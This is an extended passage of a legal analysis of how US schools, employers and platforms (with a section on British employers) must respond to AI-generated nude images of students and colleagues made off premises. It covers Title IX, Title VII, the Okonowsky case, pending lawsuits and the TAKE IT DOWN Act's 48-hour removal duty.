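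Under these rulings, the school in the invented example is not liable under Title IX for what happened on Saturday, because nobody there knew about the picture and the boy made it in a place the school did not control. The Sunday group chat is probably outside the school's program too. But the principal learns from the mother's email that thirty classmates will be at school with the girl the next morning. If the principal does nothing and the harassment continues on the bus, the control element is easy to meet. If the principal separates the students and warns the group, she has probably met her duty even if a boy still shows others the picture.

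The Lafourche case in Louisiana would also depend on the school's response. Few judges would find a school deliberately indifferent because it spent a day investigating. The family would have a better argument about the following weeks, when the district kept the girl out of her school.

### Three suits over images

Three pending or recent suits test these rules on different facts. The families' accounts are still allegations. The Utah district shares its name with the Supreme Court case only by coincidence.

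| | Lancaster Country Day School, Pennsylvania | Davis School District, Utah | Las Virgenes Unified, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of school | Private | Public | Public |
| Images | AI-generated nudes of classmates | Real nudes, and girls' faces on nude bodies | Secret shower footage and AI-generated nudes |
| Main complaint | Ignored a tip for six months | Left boys unpunished after repeated reports | Failed to act on seven months of reports |
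| School's position | Law enforcement already had the tip | None filed when the suit became public | Conduct was off campus, and the sheriff investigated |
| Stage | Second amended complaint, November 2026 | Filed October 2026 | Filed by July 2025 |

The Lancaster families sued in federal court on June 15, 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*). *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes their current complaint, which has 13 students and 18 parents as plaintiffs. It includes claims against the school under Title IX, for negligence and for negligent infliction of emotional distress. The families also sued the two boys, the boys' parents and up to ten AI companies they can't yet identify.

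The families allege that after the November 2023 tip, the school interviewed the accused boy, who denied it, but questioned no other students, checked no devices and told no parents of possible victims. They also allege that the school later discouraged students from talking to the police, and that an administrator told parents "boys will be boys".

The school asked the judge in July 2026 to dismiss the case. According to WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026), the school argued that the tip came through Safe2Say, the state attorney general's tip line, so law enforcement already had it and could have investigated. The school says it ran its own inquiry and reported the findings to the attorney general's office in December 2023. But that office usually passes tips on to the police or the school rather than investigating them itself. The families have since amended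 their complaint, so the school will have to answer the new version or ask again for dismissal.

The school's defence bears mainly on negligence. Title IX liability depends on what the school did for its students, and a call to the police doesn't settle that. But the families will have serious difficulty showing that the school controlled the setting, since the boys apparently made the pictures at home and allegedly shared them through services such as Discord. Some girls didn't learn of the pictures until November 2024, so they could hardly have been avoiding class because of them before then. The families need evidence of harassment or fear at school, or a judge willing to treat the pictures made after the tip as harassment in a setting the school controlled.

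The Utah plaintiffs have a more conventional Title IX case. The Salt Lake Tribune's *In a Utah high school, boys shared nude and fake photos* (2026) reports that two former Syracuse High School students, both now 20, sued on October 22, 2026. One alleges that nude pictures she had taken of herself at 14 appeared in a private Snapchat group of boys at her school, and that she took a copy of the chat to the front office in 2023. According to KSL's *Former Syracuse students sue school district over alleged sexual harassment*, the women also allege that a public Instagram account ranked girls by supposed promiscuity, put their faces on nude bodies and included rape threats.

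The women say the principal told one girl and her parents not to "ruin these boys' lives", and that officials steered complaints into an online form and closed a Title IX investigation early. Cedar News' *Federal lawsuit accuses Davis School District of ignoring sexual harassment* (2026) also reports an allegation that administrators had the boys delete their accounts and let them return to class, after which the harassment resumed on new accounts. If the women can prove that, it would be strong evidence of indifference, because a response that is reasonable the first time can become clearly unreasonable once the school knows it has failed.

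The Utah court must follow *Rost*, so the women need a link between the accounts and the school. They can point to the reports they made there, the classmates who ran the accounts and the school's name in the Instagram handle. Another Tenth Circuit decision, *Farmer v. Kansas State University* (2019), should help them because it allows a claim when a school's inaction leaves a student vulnerable to further harassment, even if she can't show that any followed. The women also sued four administrators, but Title IX allows suits only against the institution. A claim against an individual needs another basis, usually the federal civil rights statute known as section 1983.

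*School district facing legal action over alleged nude photos incident* (Stallworth, 2025) describes a suit against Las Virgenes Unified in California over events at Calabasas High School. The girl alleges that a former friend secretly filmed her in the shower, used AI to put her face on other bodies and sent pictures around the school. Her family says the district let the other student stay in school for months while their daughter became depressed, and her mother believes officials ignored the case because of the girl's race. The girl has left the school.

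The superintendent replied that when staff heard allegations of "off-campus conduct" they immediately told the sheriff, whose special victims unit investigated. That answers the charge that the district hid a crime, but not the charge that bullying went on at school for seven months. *Rost* shows that relying on the police can be reasonable, but the police can't change a timetable or stop taunts in a corridor. The family may also be able to sue whoever made the pictures. PetaPixel's *California School District Faces Lawsuit After Student Shares AI Nude Photos* cites a 2020 state law that allows up to $150,000 in damages for malicious sexual deepfakes.

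### How federal money reaches a private school

Title IX applies to a private school only if it receives federal financial assistance. To meet that requirement, the Lancaster families rely on the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), which gave employers forgivable loans during the pandemic, and E-Rate, which subsidizes schools' internet and phone costs.

The PPP argument has some support. In June 2022 a federal judge in North Carolina found that a private school that had borrowed PPP money could be subject to Title IX (Ames, Brancely and McGintee, 2022, *PPP Loan Subjects a Private K-12 School to Title IX*). But the law firm Nixon Peabody (2022) read the government's guidance to mean that the duties end once the loan is repaid or forgiven. The program stopped lending in 2021, so any duties may have ended before the tip came in November 2023. In a disability case, another private school in Pennsylvania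 has argued that it had no qualifying federal aid in the relevant period, according to the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore.

E-Rate fits the dates better if the school was receiving discounts in 2023 and 2024. But telephone companies pay for most of the program through mandatory contributions, which makes it harder to show that the discounts are federal funding. In *Wisconsin Bell v. United States ex rel. Heath* (2025), a fraud case, the Supreme Court held that at least part of the money came from the government. The families can cite that decision, but the Court was interpreting a different statute. A third possible source is a school's tax exemption, which the Fourth Circuit rejected in 2024 as a basis for Title IX. The Title IX claim could fail over funding before a court considers what the school did.

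### Negligence and immunity

A negligence claim doesn't depend on whether the school receives federal money. The victim has to show that the school owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused her harm. She can rely on what the school should have known and need not prove deliberate indifference. The Supreme Court observed in *Davis* that state courts routinely uphold claims against schools for failing to protect students from one another.

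A negligence claim may also bring more money than a Title IX claim. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled out damages for emotional distress under two similar funding laws, and lower courts have mostly applied that ruling to Title IX. An earlier decision excluded punitive damages under such laws. Since distress is the main injury from a fake nude, a girl who wins under Title IX could recover little more than the cost of therapy or a new school.

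Government immunity often blocks negligence claims against public schools. Pennsylvania lets people sue school districts only for listed kinds of negligence. A 2019 amendment added sexual abuse to the list, but it covers assaults, not crimes involving images. The Utah Supreme Court held in *Ledfors v. Emery County School District* (1993) that a district was immune after boys beat up a classmate in gym class, because the injury arose from a battery. That may help explain why the Utah women's lawyer has emphasized federal law.

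California is more open to such claims, but section 44808 of its Education Code generally relieves districts of responsibility for students who are off school property. The district could cite that section and argue that the conduct happened off campus. The family could cite *Hoyem v. Manhattan Beach City School District* (1978), in which the state supreme court held that a district can be liable for an off-campus injury if poor supervision on campus led to it. AB 772's bar on liability would not help the district, because it doesn't cover negligence claims like this one.

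A private school has no government immunity, so the Lancaster families' negligence claim may be stronger than their Title IX claim. They still have to prove causation. They can argue that a prompt call to the police would have prevented the pictures the boys made after November 2023, but the school's silence at most delayed the discovery of earlier pictures. The families must also persuade the judge that a school's duty of care extends to what its students do at home, at least once someone has warned the school.

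Some states' discrimination laws also make it easier than Title IX does to hold a school liable. In *L.W. v. Toms River Regional Schools* (2007), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a district can be liable if it knew or should have known about student harassment and failed to take reasonable steps to end it.

### Between two lawsuits

Administrators often say that the boy's parents could sue over free speech if they suspend him, and that the girl's parents could sue under Title IX if they don't. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), reporting on cases in the Radnor and Council Rock districts, found that schools say they have limited power to police students off campus. Parents in Council Rock said administrators took five days to contact the police about deepfakes.

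Justice Anthony Kennedy predicted this conflict in his dissent in *Davis*, warning that students' demands for protection from a hostile environment would clash with other students' free-speech claims. The majority answered that a school may reasonably refrain from discipline that would expose it to constitutional claims. A principal who has good legal reasons not to suspend the boy, and who protects the girl in other ways, is therefore not deliberately indifferent.

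Title IX and the First Amendment also conflict less than administrators fear. Harassment bad enough to create a Title IX duty will nearly always be the "serious or severe" harassment of particular people that *Mahanoy* lets schools regulate. The response Title IX requires also need not be a punishment. The Virginia university in *Hurley* blamed the First Amendment for its inaction, but the Fourth Circuit pointed out that it could have denounced the harassment, held an assembly or offered counselling without restricting anyone's speech. A school can take the same steps when a girl's picture has reached only two phones and suspending the boy would be risky.

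Qualified immunity protects administrators who do suspend a student from having to pay damages personally, unless earlier rulings made it clear that they were breaking the law. There is so little case law on AI-generated images that a principal who suspends a boy for posting one in a class group chat would probably be protected. Her district doesn't have that immunity and may have to pay the boy's legal fees if he sues and wins.

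The harder conflict is between acting quickly and following the required procedure. Under the 2020 rule, a school can't punish a student for Title IX sexual harassment until it finishes a formal process that gives both sides at least ten days to review the evidence and ten more to respond to the investigator's report. If the school classes the Sunday post as outside its program, it can use its ordinary suspension procedure, which may take an afternoon. A boy who posted the picture from home may therefore be punished weeks before one who showed it on the bus. In the meantime, the school can use supportive measures to keep the boy from the bus away from the girl.

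## Employers and images made off duty

The First Amendment doesn't restrict private employers in the United States as it does public schools, and in every state except Montana they can usually dismiss workers at will, meaning for any reason the law doesn't forbid. A company that learns an employee has made a fake nude of a colleague can generally fire him that day, wherever he made it. It can also do nothing unless the law requires it to act, so the colleague in the picture mostly needs to know when the law does.

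### What the colleague has to prove

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with 15 or more workers from discriminating by sex. Since *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Supreme Court has read that ban to cover a hostile work environment. The victim must show that she faced unwelcome conduct because of her sex, that it was severe or pervasive enough to change her conditions of work, and that the employer is responsible for it. Both she and a reasonable person in her position must find the workplace hostile. Judges consider how often the conduct happened, how serious it was, whether it threatened or humiliated her, and whether it interfered with her work.

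The workplace harassment test is easier to meet than the one for schools, which requires harassment to be both severe and pervasive. The more serious each act is, the fewer an employee needs to show. But the Supreme Court has held that isolated incidents don't count unless they are extremely serious, and few judges have had to decide whether a single AI-generated intimate image is serious enough.

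A New York ruling suggests that it matters a great deal whether an image depicts the person complaining about it. In July 2026 a federal judge in Brooklyn ruled against a city education employee who had complained about sexist memes in a staff group chat, according to Pospis Law's *Sex-Based Hostile Work Environment Claim Dismissed on Summary Judgment* (2026). The memes included a cartoon of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez with most of her clothes off. The judge noted that none of the images depicted the plaintiff, and contrasted them with two earlier New York cases, from 2015 and 2017, in which people had circulated pictures of the plaintiff's face on nude bodies. Those cases predate nudify tools, which produce more convincing versions of the same kind of image. In both, however, the pictures circulated within the workplace, so they don't settle whether the same reasoning applies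 to images made off duty.

An employer's responsibility depends on who the harasser was. If it was a supervisor, meaning someone the employer has empowered to hire, fire, demote or the like, the employer is liable unless it can prove that it took reasonable care and that the victim unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure. It loses that defence if the supervisor demoted or dismissed the victim as part of the harassment. If the harasser was an ordinary colleague, the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the employer knew or should have known about the harassment and failed to take reasonable steps to stop it. Negligence is still much easier to prove than the deliberate indifference a student must prove under Title IX.

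### Okonowsky and the lieutenant's Instagram page

In July 2024, a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel dealt directly with off-duty posts in *Okonowsky v. Garland*, a case about a federal prison in Lompoc, California (Wardlaw, 2024). The trial judge had ended the case before trial, so the panel had to assume that a jury would believe the plaintiff's evidence.

Lindsay Okonowsky was the psychologist for a prison's special housing unit. In January 2020 Steven Hellman, a lieutenant who supervised the unit's guards, started an anonymous Instagram page. It soon had hundreds of posts, many sexist or racist, and more than 100 prison employees followed it, including the human resources manager and the union president. Okonowsky found it that February, when Instagram suggested it to her. One post was a joke about shooting the unit's psychologist. She had invited the guards, who were all men, to a party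 at her home, and in another post Hellman joked that they would have group sex with her there. She cancelled the party.

Okonowsky complained the next day. The safety manager told her that the posts were funny and that he was "Sorry, not sorry". The investigator saw no problem with the page and took three weeks to pass the case to internal affairs, partly because he "could not figure out how to print the memes". Within hours of her complaining to the safety manager again, a post that she took as a threat appeared on Hellman's page. The prison moved her to another building with her consent. The human resources manager already knew that the page was Hellman's, but the prison moved him only after she named him in a memo three weeks later. In April a new warden had a team assess the threat, and the prison ordered Hellman to stop. He went on posting for about a month. The page then disappeared,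 and nobody recorded why. Okonowsky later transferred to a prison in Texas.

The trial judge had counted only the five posts that she thought were aimed at Okonowsky because of her sex, and had found that all five "occurred entirely outside of the workplace". Wardlaw rejected this, reasoning that it makes little sense to give a social media post a single location when colleagues can read, like and share it from anywhere, including their desks. The legal question is whether the conduct affected Okonowsky's working environment, and conduct that happens wholly off site is relevant to the extent that it does. Posts about other women also counted, as did non-sexual posts meant to frighten her out of complaining. So did the managers' behaviour, because an employer can make the workplace hostile by laughing off a complaint. On this point the panel relied on an earlier case, *Little v. Windermere*,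 in which a business client had raped an employee away from work and her employer had then treated her badly.

The panel also found that a jury could fault the prison's remedy. An employer must act promptly and effectively, and must try something else if its first attempt fails. The prison told Hellman that it would not tolerate more posts but let him keep posting. The panel ruled that a jury should decide whether Okonowsky wins.

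Much of this applies to a fake nude passed among colleagues after hours. It's enough to show that the woman in the picture now works among people who have seen it and that this has changed her job, for example because she avoids meetings with them. Nobody has to prove that the maker used a work phone or that anyone opened the file at the office. The employer's position is much worse if managers are in the chat and keep quiet.

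But Okonowsky had stronger facts in some respects. An officer whose subordinates were supposed to protect her from inmates posted for months, and many of his posts were about the prison itself. A single picture in a private chat is an isolated incident and possibly less frightening, though more degrading than most of what Hellman posted. The panel also didn't decide whether conduct entirely separate from the workplace can support a claim by itself. The government cited an unpublished decision saying it can't, and the judges replied that the principle, right or wrong, was irrelevant to a page about the prison. A company could still make that argument if the image never reached anyone at work. *Okonowsky* binds federal courts only in the Ninth Circuit, which covers western states, although judges elsewhere may follow it.

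### The EEOC guidance and its withdrawal

In April 2024, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, issued harassment guidance for employers that stayed in place for less than two years. According to Littler's *EEOC Updates Workplace Harassment Guidance*, the guidance's list of conduct that can amount to harassment included sharing sexually demeaning depictions of people, "including AI-generated and deepfake images and videos".

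The EEOC's position on off-site conduct was close to the Ninth Circuit's. Covington's *EEOC Issues New Guidance on Workplace Harassment* (2024) reports that a social media post would not generally support a claim on its own, but could contribute to one if it targeted a particular employee or if colleagues discussed it. The commission applied the same approach to private phones and computers. It thought people were increasingly likely to use social media to spread intimate images, "real or computer generated", in ways that contributed to a hostile workplace, as quoted in Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

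The commission withdrew the whole document, including the passages on AI images, on January 22, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Vote Revokes Guidance Shielding Transgender Employees* (2026) shows that the dispute was about gender identity, and that a federal judge in Texas had already struck out the passages on transgender workers in May 2025. When the EEOC announced the 2–1 vote, its chair, Andrea Lucas, said that federal discrimination laws and Supreme Court precedent "remain firmly in place".

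She was right about the law. The guidance never bound courts, and the Ninth Circuit based *Okonowsky* on its own and the Supreme Court's precedents. The withdrawal matters more in practice. A human resources officer who doubts that a picture from a private phone is the company's business no longer has a current federal document to resolve that doubt. A victim has 180 or 300 days to file a charge, depending on the state, and can't be sure how much interest the agency will take in it.

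Some state laws protect workers more than Title VII does. Since 2019, workers in New York have not had to show that harassment was severe or pervasive. Employers there can still defeat a claim by showing that the conduct amounted to no more than petty slights or trivial inconveniences, but a fake nude is more serious than that.

### Limits on firing the maker

Employers who want to act sometimes find that a worker has more protection than at-will employment suggests.

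Several states restrict dismissal for what people do in their own time. Colorado's statute covers any lawful activity off the premises outside working hours, with exceptions for conflicts of interest and for restrictions reasonably related to the worker's job. New York's covers legal recreational activities, and courts have read it narrowly enough to exclude dating a colleague. In *Coats v. Dish Network* (2015), the Colorado Supreme Court upheld the firing of a man who had used medical marijuana at home, because the statute protects only activities that are lawful under both state and federal law. A worker who shares a fake nude of a colleague has often committed a crime and so lost this protection. A worker who only made the image may not have broken the law if the colleague is an adult and the state punishes sharing but not making. He could then argue that Colorado's statute protects him,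 though his employer would probably win by arguing that treating colleagues decently is part of every job.

Connecticut protects private-sector employees who exercise First Amendment rights, unless doing so substantially interferes with their work or working relationships. An employer can easily show such interference once the colleague depicted knows about the image.

Labor law can protect other messages in a group chat where workers share fake nudes of a colleague. The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector workers, unionized or not, the right to discuss pay and working conditions together. In *Stericycle* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that a workplace rule is presumptively unlawful if employees could reasonably read it as discouraging such talk, unless the employer proves that a narrower rule would not serve its legitimate purpose. A ban on making or sharing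 sexual images of colleagues without consent is not vulnerable under that test, but a ban on "posts that embarrass the company or its staff" is, because it could cover a complaint about a bad manager. Staff chats usually mix gossip with talk about shifts and pay, so an employer that punishes everyone in the chat, or demands to read all of it, risks punishing protected conversation. In 2015 the Second Circuit upheld a ruling that a Connecticut bar had broken the law by firing a worker who "liked" a Facebook complaint about tax withholding. Liking a colleague's fake nude is not protected, but the employer should be able to show which message the worker liked.

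Union contracts usually replace at-will employment with a requirement of just cause. Arbitrators, who decide disputes under those contracts, generally don't uphold dismissal for off-duty conduct unless it harmed the business, made the worker unable to do his job, or made colleagues reluctant to work with him. This nexus rule is much like the one for schools, and the woman's refusal to share a shift with him is often the best evidence of the link. He can ask for a union representative at any interview he reasonably expects to lead to discipline. If she belongs to the same union, it must represent them both fairly.

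### Public employees

The First Amendment protects public employees, including most teachers, police officers and prison staff, less than it protects students. Under *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a court first asks whether the employee was speaking as a citizen on a matter of public concern. If so, it weighs that speech against the employer's interest in running its service efficiently. If not, the employee almost always loses.

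In August 2025, the Seventh Circuit upheld a public school teacher's dismissal over Facebook posts, even though the subject was politics (*Hedgepeth v. Britton*, Maldonado, 2025). Jeanne Hedgepeth had taught social studies in Palatine, Illinois, for twenty years and already had two suspensions and warnings of possible dismissal. After the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, she posted racially insensitive comments on a private account followed mostly by former students. The board dismissed her after current students, alumni, parents and other teachers complained, according to the school boards' association in IASB's *Hedgepeth v. Britton* (2025). The judges found that the district's interest in dealing with disruption, and preventing more of it, outweighed her interest in speaking, according to the district's own lawyers in Franczek's *School District Wins Appeal in Teacher's First Amendment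 Challenge*. They also thought she should have expected the posts to spread, according to LCW's *Court Affirms Termination of Public High School Teacher over Facebook Posts*.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the fired teacher's appeal on May 18, 2026. Franczek's *Supreme Court Declines Review In Case Involving Teacher Fired Over Disruptive* (2026) advises districts to record complaints, lost lessons and press coverage from the start, because claiming disruption without evidence is not enough.

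A public employer dealing with a fake nude of a colleague should rarely need to reach the balancing step. In *City of San Diego v. Roe* (2004), a police officer had sold videos of himself stripping off a police uniform, and the Supreme Court held that this was not speech on a matter of public concern. A sexual fake of a colleague has even less to do with public affairs. The employer can still get the procedure wrong. Under *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), public employees who can be dismissed only for cause are entitled to notice of the charge, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond before they lose their jobs.

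### The colleague's picture, from Saturday to Monday

In the invented example, the company has no duty while the employee keeps his Saturday picture of a teammate to himself. If his flatmate emails human resources about it, the company may still have no duty, because the teammate doesn't know about the picture and nothing about her work has changed. If the flatmate has told her too, she has to sit beside a man who made pornography of her, and if the company fails to act on her complaint, it may create the hostile environment itself, on the reasoning in *Little*. It should at least separate them by moving him rather than her.

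Suppose an off-duty employee makes an AI-generated nude image of a colleague and sends it to two teammates on a Saturday night. One of them is the team's shift manager, and company policy requires managers to report harassment. Courts commonly treat what such a manager knows as known to the employer. The company might therefore be on notice that night and have to respond promptly from then, even if the manager laughed along and nobody at head office knew. If both teammates are junior staff who say nothing, the company has no notice.

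On Sunday the image reaches a private staff chat. The woman hears about it and writes to human resources, and the company now has to investigate and stop the harassment. It can interview the people in the chat, tell them to delete the picture and not pass it on, and discipline anyone who made it, posted it or added sexual comments. Like a school, it can do all this without a copy of the picture. It can't search anyone's personal phone, and many states also forbid it to demand passwords to private accounts. In the Ninth Circuit, an adequate remedy for harassment by a colleague has to include some form of discipline, so reminding all staff to be respectful would probably not be enough.

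Suppose one of the friends shows the picture round the break room on Monday. The matter is no longer private, and the woman in it has an ordinary claim about sexual images at work. The company may still avoid liability if it responds quickly, because under the negligence rule it is liable for its own failure, not for the friend's behaviour. If she reported the chat on Sunday afternoon and human resources didn't open her email until Wednesday, a jury may think the company should have read it sooner.

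There is little case law so far on colleagues who make such images with AI. In the best-known American workplace dispute, the images came from strangers. Bree Smith, a former television meteorologist in Nashville, has described how impostors used fake sexual images of her to get money from viewers, and has alleged in a lawsuit that her station did too little to help. An employer can't discipline a stranger, but it can warn the public, help the employee report the accounts and give her time to deal with the police.

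### Teachers targeted by their students

In schools, the person harassing an employee is often a student, and many of the sexual deepfakes that teachers reported to CDT showed staff. Angela Tipton, a teacher in Indianapolis, told Indiana lawmakers in 2024 that students had shared a picture with her face on a nude body. In Melbourne the same year, a Catholic boys' school expelled a student over fake sexual images of a teacher. In an emergency survey by a South Korean teachers' union in August 2024, some 500 people reported being victims, about 200 of them teachers. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the survey can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, but it does show that teachers are targeted as well as pupils.

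A school owes a targeted teacher the duties of an employer. The EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on Harassment in the Workplace* (2024), since withdrawn, listed students, along with customers and hospital patients, among the non-employees whose harassment an employer must address, under the same negligence standard as for colleagues. Most courts had taken that view of non-employees for years, and in *Okonowsky* the Ninth Circuit quoted a statement that all the federal circuits agreed. The Sixth Circuit broke with that view in *Bivens v. Zep* (2025), a case about a customer. It held that an employer is liable for harassment by a non-employee only if it meant the harassment to happen or was substantially certain that it would. A teacher in one of the Sixth Circuit's states (Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee) who sues over pictures her students made therefore has a much harder case than one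 in California.

Where the negligence rule still applies, what a school must do depends on how much control it has over the harasser. It controls students far more closely than a shop controls its customers, but it can't dismiss a student at will, and free-speech law may stop it from suspending a boy who sent a fake nude of his teacher to two friends. State discipline rules can also leave out conduct aimed at staff, as California's definition of bullying does. The school must still protect the teacher. It can move the boy to another class, make sure she never has to supervise him alone, tell her what it knows, and support her if she goes to the police. Moving the teacher is riskier. The Lompoc prison transferred Okonowsky at once, with her agreement, but she still ran into Hellman on her first day back.

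Teachers may also hesitate to complain because a formal complaint lets more people know about the picture, which could weaken their authority in the classroom. Title VII forbids employers to retaliate against people who report harassment, but it doesn't keep pupils from talking about the picture.

### Britain

British employers have less power to dismiss workers but a stronger duty to prevent harassment. Workers with enough service, currently two years, can claim unfair dismissal, so the employer needs a genuine belief in the worker's guilt, based on a reasonable investigation, and a link between what the worker did at home and the job.

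Since October 2024, employers in England, Scotland and Wales have had to take reasonable steps to prevent the sexual harassment of their staff, whether or not anyone has complained. The Employment Rights Act 2025 strengthened this to "all reasonable steps" from October 2026. A tribunal can add up to 25% to a victim's compensation if her employer broke the duty, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can enforce it directly. But a worker can't bring a claim for breach of the duty alone. She first has to win a harassment claim, and if the harasser was a colleague, she has to show that he acted in the course of his employment.

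*Forbes v LHR Airport* (2019) shows how that requirement can defeat a claim about an off-duty post. A security officer at Heathrow shared a picture of a golliwog, a racist caricature doll, on her private Facebook page. A colleague showed it to Mr Forbes at work, and he complained. The airport gave her a final written warning. It later put the two on duty together, and moved him when he objected. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld a finding that she had not posted the picture in the course of her employment. She wasn't at work, the page was private, and she had mentioned neither the airport nor any colleague. The tribunal declined to lay down a general rule because the answer depends on the facts of each case.

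The most important difference between the post in *Forbes* and a fake nude in a staff chat is that the fake nude is of a colleague and is shared with her workmates. A tribunal could well find a sufficient connection with work on Sunday, and almost certainly would for the break room on Monday. For Saturday, the maker would have a good argument from *Forbes*. Heathrow had still disciplined its officer, so an employer can have the power to act on a picture for which it isn't legally responsible.

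The 2025 Act also made employers liable, from October 2026, if they fail to take all reasonable steps to stop third parties from harassing staff in the course of their work. Pupils count as third parties, so a school in England can now be liable when pupils taunt a teacher in class over a fake nude of her. Other employees are not third parties under the Act. If a tribunal decides that a colleague who posted a picture from home was acting outside his employment, neither rule makes the employer liable for the post, and the woman pictured must base her claim on what happened when she returned to work.

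## Platforms and the removal of images made elsewhere

A public school usually has to show some link between itself and what a student did at home before it can act, but a platform only needs to be hosting the image. If a boy makes a nude image of a classmate in his bedroom and posts it on Snapchat, Snapchat can delete it without asking where he made it or whether anyone at school has seen it. If someone saves the picture and posts it on Discord, only Discord can remove that copy, so the girl has to report it there too.

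The First Amendment doesn't stop a private company from deleting a post. The Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on platform safety, notes that the vast majority of platforms already ban intimate images shared without consent. Until recently, a platform that ignored its own ban risked little, because a 1996 law known as Section 230 generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish these images and, since May 19, 2026, has required platforms to remove them on request.

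### What a platform has to do

The duty applies to a "covered platform", meaning a website, app or other online service that serves the public and mainly provides a forum for user content, including messages, videos, images, games and audio files. A site that regularly publishes or hosts non-consensual intimate images also counts. Congress excluded broadband providers, email, and sites whose operators choose most of the content, such as a newspaper with a comment section. Nonprofit platforms have the same duty, according to the law firm Wiley's *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026).

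Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, writing for a privacy professionals' association, think the definition applies to each service separately, so a company in another business might have the duty for a forum it runs on the side. A chat system open only to a company's staff probably doesn't serve the public. If someone posts a fake nude of a colleague there, the employer has to delete it.

A platform must offer a process for requesting removal and explain it in plain language where people will see it. A valid request is in writing and contains:

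1. the signature, physical or electronic, of the person shown or of someone authorized to act for her;
2. enough information for the platform to identify and find the picture;
3. a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is not consensual, with any relevant details;
4. contact details.

A girl asking a platform to remove a nude image of her doesn't have to name the maker, prove that the picture is fake or file a police report. She doesn't need an account on the platform either, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces the removal duty. Finding the picture is the hard part for a girl who isn't in the group chat. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, advises platforms to ask for post numbers, web addresses and usernames. A friend in the chat can write these down for her without copying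 the picture.

The platform must remove the picture as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after it receives a valid request. If the girl in the example sends hers at 8 p.m. on Sunday, the platform has until 8 p.m. on Tuesday. By then she may have spent two days at school with people who have seen the picture, so the principal can't leave the problem to the platform.

Within the same 48 hours, the platform must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". The FTC reads this to mean that the girl doesn't have to report each duplicate. Orrick thinks it is unclear how much effort is reasonable. It is also unclear whether a copy is "known" only if the platform has already noticed it, or whether the platform has to search for copies.

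A platform that deletes a picture in good faith isn't liable to the person who posted it if the circumstances made it apparent that the picture was published unlawfully, even if it turns out to be lawful. A platform that doesn't reasonably comply with the removal duty faces civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure can count as a separate violation under the general statute that the FTC enforces. A picture left up for ten days past the deadline could in theory cost the platform $530,880. The penalty would go to the government, and the Act gives the girl no right to sue the platform for missing the deadline.

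### Enforcement since May 2026

In the week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 companies, including Apple, Discord, Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of the Act's requirements (FTC, 2026). He also asked for things the Act doesn't require, such as a tracking number for each request and an explanation when a platform refuses one. On the day enforcement began, the agency opened a complaint site, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, for reports of platforms that leave an image up more than 48 hours after a removal request or have no working way to make one.

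On May 20 the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen companies it did not name. In the published template (FTC, 2026), the agency told each company that staff had reason to believe it was a covered platform without a removal process, and gave it 48 hours to contact the agency. The FTC added that the letter was not a formal determination. The template's file name includes the word "nudify", so at least some of the recipients probably offered nudify tools.

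Since then the agency has mostly encouraged the public to report problems. In September it issued *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and it scheduled a December event for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have sued any platform over the removal duty.

The lack of a public case is a little surprising if the law firm Reed Smith is right that violations are easy to detect. In its view, a missing notice is itself a violation, and one complaint is enough if it shows a valid request and a picture that is still online. Platforms could dispute that, because the Act punishes only a failure to "reasonably" comply. FTC investigations are also usually confidential and often last longer than six months, so the lack of a public case doesn't mean that platforms are complying.

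Federal prosecutors have acted faster, but against people and sites that publish the images. Orrick reported two arrests in New York, and TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) describes the seizure of several web domains in June.

The FTC tells victims that only platforms can remove a picture. A complaint to the agency may lead to a penalty months later, but it won't get the image taken down within days. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, by contrast, can order a platform to remove an intimate image, normally within 24 hours.

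### Private and encrypted messages

Many fake nudes of classmates spread through private messages, and the Act is least clear about those. Its definition of a platform includes services for messages, and the FTC's business guide lists messages among the places where intimate content might appear. But a victim can request removal only of a picture "published" on the platform, and it is unclear whether a message to two friends counts as publishing. The Act's criminal provisions leave the same doubt. The company has little reason to dispute a request, since the good-faith protection covers it if it deletes the picture.

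The Act makes no exception for end-to-end encrypted services, whose operators can't search messages for the picture. Such a company may be able to act if someone in the chat reports the message, because many apps then send the company a readable copy. Even then, it may be unable to delete the file from the phones of people who have already received it. The FTC would have difficulty arguing that a company failed to reasonably comply by not doing something it can't do. EFF has warned that the threat of penalties could push companies to drop encryption, which would leave all their users with less privacy.

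No platform holds a picture that is sent directly between phones over a wireless link, or one that a boy shows on his phone on the bus, so nobody has a duty to remove it. The Act also excludes email, so it doesn't cover a picture emailed round a class, although a school can delete the picture from its own mail system. The police and the school are the only institutions that can deal with these copies.

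### Near-copies, revealing pictures and distant sites

A screenshot of an image looks the same as the original but is a different file, so a platform could argue that it is not an "identical" copy and wait for a separate removal request. Running the same photo through a nudify tool again produces a new image with a different body, which is not a copy at all. The FTC suggests, but does not require, that platforms consider technology that stops removed images from reappearing.

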